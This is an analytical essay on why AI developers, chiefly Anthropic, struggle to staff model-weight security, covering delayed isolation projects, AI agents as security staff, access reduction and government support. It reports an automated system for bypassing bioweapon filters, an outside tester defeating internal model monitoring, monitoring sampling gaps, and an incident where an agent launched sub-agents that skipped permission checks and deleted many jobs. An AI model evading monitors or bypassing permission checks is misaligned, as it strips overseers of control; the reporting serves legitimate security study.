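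In May, Anthropic delayed the first phase of the extreme-security project from 15 May to 30 September to concentrate on the general improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive.

Anthropic was choosing between two security projects, not between security and research, and it didn't have enough of something to do both on time. If it was short of engineers who could do either job, the delay supports the shortage explanation. But Anthropic had thousands of other employees and could have moved some good engineers over from products and research. They would have been little help in spotting spies, but they could probably have built much of a test network.

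The October update is better evidence for the priority explanation. Anthropic spent most of its effort measuring how much productivity its staff would lose in the secure environment, and neglected physical security "in favor of other work". Measuring that loss first is sensible, but a company that mainly lacked experts would want to know whether it could staff such an environment, whereas Anthropic tested how much the environment would slow people down.

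Anthropic now plans to move some inference, the running of finished models, into isolated environments "in the near future". Inference is easier to isolate than research because questions and answers can pass through a narrow channel, whereas researchers change their code all day. A company that cared only about speed would start with inference, but any competent engineer would too, so the choice doesn't show which priority is behind it.

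Anthropic says it publishes the goals because many of them need people in different departments to work together, and it hopes that public goals will be a "forcing function" for coordination and prioritisation. This is close to an admission that priorities are part of the problem, since a public deadline would not make up for a lack of job applicants.

Some protections have also been under consideration for a long time. In 2024, RAND described most of its urgent recommendations as feasible. That October, Anthropic planned to give researchers tools that don't need direct access to the weights. In February 2026, a system that allowed only indirect access was still only a candidate for a pilot, and Anthropic chose other projects. Anthropic keeps parts of its roadmap secret, so it may be working on this elsewhere.

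Anthropic has accepted some inconvenience for security. It requires two people to authorise sensitive actions and limits the data that can leave its systems, according to its report on its ASL-3 protections. It also makes the holders of powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name. Anthropic seems to adopt measures that take minutes of staff time but hesitate over those that could take weeks.

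### AI agents as security staff

A developer that can't hire enough senior security staff can try to reduce the number it needs. AI agents are the obvious substitute, since they can search code for flaws all night or sort thousands of alerts and pass on the few that seem serious.

For a related task, Anthropic built an automated system to find ways around the filters that stop people using its models to make biological weapons. It compared the system with bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding these workarounds. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

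This task suits a machine because an agent can try thousands of prompts and immediately see which ones work. Code review is similar because an agent can often test whether a flaw is real. But in counterintelligence, an investigator who suspects a colleague may wait months to learn whether the suspicion was right, and can't run the case a thousand times.

Finding flaws faster also creates work. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, defenders using Claude have found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. At an hour each, confirming them would take one person more than 16 years of full-time work. Agents can do much of the confirming and write many of the fixes, but a developer would have to trust them a great deal to let them change the code around its model weights without review.

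Alerts have the same problem. Anthropic uses AI to monitor what its own models do inside the company, and researchers manually review the roughly 50 cases a week that remain after automatic filtering, according to the blog. The monitors check all of some kinds of traffic but only 0.2% of one large category. Suppose ten of the 50 cases come from that category. Checking all of it would then produce 5,000 cases a week, and reviewing them at 20 minutes each would occupy about 42 people. A filter that discarded 99% of these cases would reduce them to 50, but it could also discard a case that mattered.

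The agents themselves need supervision. The blog recounts an incident in which an employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on some of the company's most sensitive computers. The automated monitors didn't cover that employee's AI use. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. It thinks the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, though the monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

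#### Why building tools can mean hiring more people

Developers often build these tools themselves. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for job candidates, describes a team that makes its own systems for reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first. This makes sense because the company's code and risks are unusual, and an outside product would add another supplier that an attacker could compromise.

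A company that builds its own security tool has to maintain it alone, whereas customers who buy one share the salaries of the supplier's engineers. If three engineers build a tool and two have to stay to maintain it, five such tools permanently occupy ten engineers. Those tools can read most of the company's code, so somebody also has to defend them. Automation may still save labour overall, but it is likely to reduce routine review and create jobs for engineers who understand both security and AI.

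### Fewer people with access, and more help from outside

A developer can also reduce the work by giving fewer people access to the weights. If a background check takes two days, checking 1,000 people takes 2,000 days and checking 30 takes 60. With fewer accounts to watch, the security team can also spot unusual behaviour more easily. In 2024, Anthropic planned to end standing access to the weights. Employees would instead get temporary permission after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval.

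This saves more labour than anything else a developer can do alone, but it has drawbacks. Researchers who study a model's internals sometimes need the weights themselves, and building an interface that serves them well takes skilled people. Whoever runs the interface becomes the best person for a spy to recruit. The measure also does little to protect algorithmic insights.

Several developers can share one outside specialist. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks early in 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its models and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August, which shows the limit of this approach, since a developer still needs its own employees to fix the problems that outsiders find.

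Outsiders also bring risks. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. A mistake in an outside company's test environment also let Claude models get online when they broke into real computer systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic called these incidents partly "a failure of operational security".

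AI developers can't avoid relying on some outsiders for security. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that model weights can be no safer than the company whose computers hold them. Better recruits or priorities at Anthropic would fix a security flaw in a cloud provider's data centre only if they led Anthropic to demand more of the provider or to move elsewhere. Anthropic is starting to run its own data centres, which gives it more control but means it has to find its own people to secure them.

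### Help from the government

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to make SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate agencies' work on hardware, software, staff vetting, buildings and shared services such as threat intelligence. His key idea is "optionality", meaning the country would develop the tools now and decide later whether developers should use them. Building the tools wouldn't slow anyone's research, so companies would have little reason to resist.

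Several parts of the plan would save developers from having to hire people with rare skills. The NSA and other agencies would teach them how to audit their software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would make it possible for organisations without specialists to use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program does what it should. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using zero-days, break-ins and insider passwords, methods that commercial testers can't fully imitate.

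Nevo also wants a small pilot data centre that runs models but doesn't do the main training, followed by full-scale, government-owned secure facilities that would cost tens of billions of dollars.

The plan addresses the shortage of experts better than the lack of priority. Once the tools exist, someone still has to accept slower research to use them, and Nevo leaves open whether the government would require, reward or merely allow this. The NSA would also need more skilled people for its quarterly attacks at a time when it reportedly wants former staff back.

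Classified briefings reduce a security team's work, because a specific warning lets the team inspect the suspect equipment first instead of everything it owns. Rosen and Nevo both want companies to get more of this intelligence, and Nevo would speed up clearances for key staff so they can receive it. A senior person still has to turn the briefing into instructions for colleagues without clearances.

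An agency could also lend experts to developers. The Pentagon already has legal authority to exchange civilian staff with private companies. Filling all ten of the experienced posts that RAND recommends at SL4, at each of five developers, would take 50 people at any time, or 100 six-month assignments a year. That would be a lot to take from agencies that are short of leaders, and many of the experts would leave just as they had learned how the company worked. Lending a few experts to train permanent staff would be more realistic. The agency would also need rules to stop its staff from carrying one developer's secrets to another, perhaps by later taking a job there.

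The NSA has begun working with AI companies to counter foreign spying, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in December in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. Earlier press reports claimed that the agency had also asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, but the agency did not say whether it had. A developer may be less willing to show its weaknesses to an agency that wants a say in its research, and Anthropic is already fighting the NSA's parent department in court.

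### Do these measures need senior people too?

A developer that adopts these measures might need fewer senior security staff, but it would still need some. Someone senior must design and supervise the measures, and decide which alerts an agent may close by itself, whether an outside tester's finding is urgent and what to do about a classified warning.

Suppose five senior engineers spend a year building an interface to replace direct access to the weights, and one of them then maintains it. Once it is built, the company needs 20 fewer people to vet and watch employees. Over five years, the project saves far more work than it takes. But in the first year the company needs five more senior engineers, so if it is already short of them, the shortage will get worse before it gets better.

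Five developers that each build their own interface need 25 senior engineers for the year, but sharing one design would reduce that to 13, with eight to build it and one at each company to install it. This is the best practical argument for Nevo's plan, although a flaw in the shared design would expose all five companies at once.

But a developer that can't recruit its five engineers doesn't have to wait for the government. It probably employs people who could learn much of the job, and it can move them from its product and research teams if its executives are willing to delay the next model.
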